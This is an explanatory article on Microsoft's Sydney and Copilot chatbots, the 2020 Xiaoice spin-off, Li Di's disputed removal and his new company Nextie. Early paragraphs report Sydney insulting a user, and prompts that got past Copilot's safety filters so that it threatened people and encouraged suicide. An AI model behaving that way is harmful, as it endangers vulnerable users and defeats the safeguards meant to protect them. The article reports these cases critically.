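The episode partly supports Lee's argument for public trials, because short tests can easily miss a flaw that appears mainly in long conversations. But Microsoft had already tested versions of Sydney in India. In November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving, and quoted it as calling the user "either desperate or delusional" and saying that nobody would listen. If the quoted exchange is genuine, the problem had surfaced in a smaller trial more than two months before the launch, and Microsoft either missed the report or did not act on it adequately, which more public testing would not have fixed.

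Microsoft handled the consequences better than it had with Tay. A waiting list restricted access, the chatbot replied in private sessions instead of posting to Twitter, and the company could impose limits without taking the product down. These precautions reduced the damage, but they did not prevent the hostile replies, and neither did the principles that Scott credited to Tay.

In February 2024 users found prompts that made the same chatbot, by then called Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that the users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". The company had said much the same about Tay's users in March 2016. By the standard Nadella set in London, Microsoft was responsible for foreseeing such attempts.

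## Xiaoice's 2020 spin-off and Li Di's departure

On 13 July 2020, four years after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft announced that it would turn the Xiaoice business into an independent company, with Harry Shum as chairman and Li Di as chief executive. Chen Zhan became general manager of the Japanese subsidiary, which ran Rinna. Microsoft said in a statement, reproduced in Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020), that it would license all Xiaoice technologies to the new company and keep an investment in it. GeekWire reported that Microsoft did not disclose the size of this stake. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) called it a small share and reported that the new company would hold all of Xiaoice's brands, products and existing contracts.

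Li was already running Xiaoice, so his appointment changed little. Shum, who had given up his post at Microsoft that March, was returning to Xiaoice. Microsoft did not say how much of the company either man would own. Li later blamed the company's ownership for his removal.

Microsoft's statement also left out the job losses. Caixin reported that 130 to 140 full-time employees, about two thirds of the staff, would probably lose their jobs, and that the new company would keep 50 to 60 people in China and 10 in Japan. An anonymous investor told Caixin the company would be worth around $700 million, or at least $10 million for each employee it kept. A buyer at that price would be paying mostly for its technology, brand and 660 million subscribed users.

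### Why Microsoft let Xiaoice go

Microsoft said it wanted the team to develop and sell its technology faster in local markets, and to provide the customised services that customers had been asking for. Those customers included banks, retailers, car makers, property companies and textile firms. Lu Yanxia, an analyst at the market research company IDC, told Caixin that an independent Xiaoice could improve its Chinese and its regional dialects and win more customers in traditional industries. But she said it was still unclear why Microsoft had given Xiaoice up or what the new company planned to do.

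The job cuts are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's stated aims of faster innovation and more custom work, since they removed two thirds of the people doing that work. Microsoft was also promising existing customers "the same level and quality of service" at the time. Saving money was probably part of the motive, although Microsoft never said so.

Xiaoice's earnings were in doubt too. The investor who gave Caixin the valuation was undecided about investing in the new company because of concerns about its business model. Caixin thought that a chatbot designed for conversation, rather than for answering questions or obeying commands, could be "a blessing or a curse". The team had spent years lengthening conversations, which cost money to run but don't necessarily bring any in.

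Caixin reported that poor relations between China and the United States, and fear of a technological cold war, were also thought to have hastened the spin-off. But it said rumours of one had been circulating for years, so the tension explains the timing better than the idea. In Global Times' *Microsoft divests Xiaoice amid China-US tech contest* (2020), Liu Dingding, an independent analyst in Beijing, thought that Microsoft mainly wanted to adapt Xiaoice to China, where it saw commercial benefits and more uses for the technology than in the United States. He also thought the decision showed that some American companies were still willing to work with Chinese ones. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and had reason to favour that interpretation. The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft reduced its exposure to the dispute without leaving the market by licensing its technology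 to a company registered in China and keeping a small stake.

Xiaoice had also been in trouble with Chinese censors. In November 2016, after CNNMoney and China Digital Times reported that the chatbot was avoiding certain questions, Microsoft confirmed that it filtered some topics. The company did not clarify whether these included politically sensitive ones (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Despite the filtering, Xiaoice went offline on a Chinese messaging platform in 2017 after political missteps, and afterwards it sidestepped questions that contained sensitive terms. Caixin wrote in 2020 that it appeared to have angered the authorities by coming too close to controversial subjects, "sometimes when baited by users to do so".

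Users had baited Tay in much the same way. Censorship may have shielded Xiaoice from abusive users, as Vanian had argued, but it also made the chatbot's own remarks a liability. An American company might have been glad to hand that liability to a Chinese one, but Microsoft's commercial reasons for selling seem stronger. Caixin did not say that Microsoft sold because of the liability, and a Chinese owner would have to satisfy the same censors. Relations between the two countries seem to have affected when Microsoft acted.

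### The independent company

Li played down the separation, telling the Chinese technology outlet Deep Echo in an interview carried by LINE Today that ties with Microsoft remained strong and that he wanted to expand into other Asian markets. In its announcement, Microsoft had named China, Japan and Indonesia, but not the United States, where it had already withdrawn Zo.

Other investors were more willing to fund Xiaoice than Caixin's source had been. TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* (2024) reports that the company had its first funding round in November 2020 and that a partnership with Microsoft China to sell AI and cloud services to large customers was announced on the 24th of that month. In July 2021 the investment firm Hillhouse led a round that valued Xiaoice at more than $1 billion. The company raised another 1 billion yuan in 2022, and TMTPost lists NetEase and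 GGV Capital among its main investors. The 2022 round was still its latest public one in January 2024, so it seems to have raised no new money, at least publicly, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when Chinese companies were competing to build their own large language models.

By then Xiaoice was selling many products besides its chatbot. It used the term "AI beings" for digital characters with their own personalities, voices and skills. It supplied businesses with "digital employees", worked with NetEase's music service on songwriting software, and in 2021 opened a social app called Xiaoice Island. In May 2023 it started a programme of "GPT clones", which imitated celebrities and ordinary people, and charged users for more elaborate replies and voice messages. TMTPost reported that 800,000 people had made clones after six months of testing and that some internet celebrities earned more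 than 100,000 yuan a month from theirs. Li claimed that Xiaoice provided over 60% of the conversational systems in cars from China's ten leading brands and generated 90% of the country's automated financial text.

Li told TMTPost that chatbots were no longer what interested users most, and that Xiaoice would not build "China's ChatGPT". He considered large models an expensive basic capability that was neither scarce nor especially difficult to make. He disagreed that more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) always make a model better, and he expected computing power to stay expensive. Xiaoice preferred what he called "hybrid models". He did not suggest that anyone had stopped him from competing.

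### Li's account of his removal

Li gave a very different explanation in a September 2026 interview with the Chinese media company Phoenix (ifeng). Zhao (2026), in *独家对话“小冰之父”*, describes Shum as Xiaoice's "actual controller" and, in effect, its dominant shareholder. According to Li, Shum stopped him and his team from training large models in China in 2023.

Li says he fought the decision and then worked around it. He obtained computing power, which Zhao says Li borrowed from Microsoft, and had the Japanese team train models. Li says that by the end of 2023 the company had made six of the top ten models in a Japanese ranking on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that its best model had beaten Meta's Llama. He hoped this would win resources for the Chinese team, but it did not. He also says that Shum would not let him buy computing power and told him to lend money to other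 companies so they could buy it.

According to Zhao, Xiaoice's top leadership also did not support Xiaoice Chain, which the company released in February 2023. It combined written steps of reasoning with the ability to take actions. Zhao compares it to DeepSeek-R1, a later Chinese model that reasons at length before answering. The comparison is generous, because Li himself concedes that chains of thought like Xiaoice Chain's were unreliable and says that a reasoning model needs further training to overcome this.

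Li's most serious allegation is that he found corrupt conduct among a group inside Xiaoice whom he associates with the dominant shareholder. He believes the group's role was to distract him and limit his power. "I was in the middle of investigating when I was taken out," he told Phoenix, and he called it absurd. He attributes his defeat to a "blind spot". He had always thought of himself as Xiaoice's founder and the person in charge, and realised too late that he could not do what he thought right because he was not the largest shareholder.

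No public reply from Shum or the company has come to light, nor has any independent evidence of the alleged corruption. Li was also promoting his next company, which opened its product to testers the day the interview appeared. His account was also a convenient explanation of why one of the pioneers of conversational AI had missed the boom in large models.

TMTPost reported in January 2024 that Rinna's large model had topped several Japanese rankings, which supports his account of the work in Japan. The evidence from China fits his account less well. On 4 January 2024 the company announced that it had registered a "Xiaoice Large Model" with the Chinese authorities, and Li told TMTPost that the company had been developing large-model technology since 2021. There could still have been a ban on further training in 2023 if the registered model was an earlier or smaller one, or came from the work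 in Japan. But Xiaoice evidently did not give up large models in China altogether.

Shum may also have had ordinary financial reasons to refuse. Zhao reports that Xiaoice had 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in the bank while it was missing the boom, and presents this as a wasted opportunity. But the company could have quickly spent that much trying to keep up with much richer competitors. This defence is weaker if Li is right that Shum wanted the company to lend money to others for the same purpose.

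In January 2024 Li presented Xiaoice's distance from the large-model race as good judgement, but in 2026 he said he had resisted keeping that distance. The earlier interview does not prove the later one false, because chief executives rarely criticise their chairmen in the press. Li was still criticising the race for size in 2026, so he may have sincerely disliked it while wanting to train his own models. Even so, the 2024 interview gave readers little idea of the conflict he now says was already under way.

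Sources also disagree about when he was removed. The summary attached to the Phoenix interview puts it in 2023, but Zhao places the struggle for control in 2024. The later date is almost certainly right, because TMTPost was still calling Li chief executive on 11 January 2024, and Zhao says Li had spent a full eleven years on a project that began in late 2013.

It is unclear who runs Xiaoice now. Reports on Li's departure do not name a successor. They treat Shum as the person with the real power during the dispute but do not say whether he is still chairman. Most of the founding team has left, and the company's main app, X Eva, has shut down.

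### Nextie

Li returned to public view in December 2025 at a demo day held by MiraclePlus, the start-up accelerator run by Qi Lu. Lu, a former Microsoft executive, supported Li's new company, Nextie. He advised Li to do what he wanted without guessing what others wanted from him, and to stay kind. When Zhao visited, Nextie had seven employees working in the accelerator's shared office. Chinese articles describe them as the original Xiaoice team, but seven people can only be a small part of that team.

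Nextie's main product is what Li calls a cognitive model. He argues that an ordinary large model learns to think by absorbing knowledge, but that its thinking then becomes tied to that knowledge. In his example, a brilliant player of the board game Go may be able to use that skill only in Go. A model that kept the way of thinking but forgot the details of the game could apply the same thinking to a business dispute. It could also be much smaller, because it would need to store fewer facts.

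The company released its first such model, Xincheng Alpha, in June 2026. It has 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. NetEase's *仅4B大小可端侧部署！卡帕西预言的「认知模型」被国产做出来了* (2026), an enthusiastic article by the technology outlet QbitAI, explains that Nextie started from an open-source reasoning model and trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The team also studied academic papers from 1800 to 2020 to work out how groups of people reach better decisions through debate, reflection, challenge and voting. It used this research to draw up five standards for judging a group's answer, including whether the answer considers enough points of view and whether anyone could put it into practice.

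QbitAI reports that the model matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 at "group intelligence" tasks. Nextie devised both the model and the standards for judging it, and a good result by those standards does not show that the model matches GPT-5.4 at anything else.

Li wants to use these models in groups of AI agents that disagree with one another. He told Phoenix that general-purpose models are too balanced for this, because one instructed to take a particular position soon drifts back to agreeing with the others. Nextie therefore keeps reminding each agent of its role until the task is finished. In September 2026 it began testing Xiaotuanzi, a product whose agents display tempers, can refuse a user's requests and can vote another agent out of the group. These behaviours are supposed to benefit the user.

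Li sees this as a continuation of his old project. "Whatever I am doing, it is called Xiaoice," he told Zhao. But he has become critical of products that offer only company. He called AI socialising a false problem, and said that using emotional intelligence just to make a virtual boyfriend "makes the thing small", because the same ability should help with every kind of task. This is only a partial change, since Xiaoice had long had practical skills as well. In his 2024 interview, Li had said that an AI partner with a long-term emotional bond was worth more than a useful product, whereas he now wants to combine the two.

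Li has changed his mind more clearly about how to measure success. The Xiaoice team had used the number of users and the length of conversations. He told Phoenix that counting daily users was worthless for a company that sells large models, because it ignores the cost of computing, and that the figure to watch was computing cost compared with revenue. By that measure, a user who talks for hours without paying adds cost but no revenue.

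New Chinese rules have meanwhile made AI companions riskier to sell. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that the rules ban AI services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". On the day they took effect, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion characters, and ByteDance's Doubao gave its users three months to move theirs to another app. One student who lost a character had been talking to it for more than five hours a day. Xiaoice's 30-minute session limit was meant to discourage such use.

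The rules may make Li's broader idea of an AI partner look prudent, but he still considers attachment commercially important. In NetEase's interview *明日新程（Nextie）创始人、“小冰之父”李笛* (2026), published on 7 December 2026, he said that efficient tools will inevitably lose to newer and cheaper ones, and that companies can charge more only for what people are attached to and cannot replace. He wants Nextie's agents to be "cognitive partners" that remember their users' feelings, argue with them and point out what they have overlooked. Regulators could find it harder to object to such a partner than to a virtual boyfriend, but users could come to depend on either.
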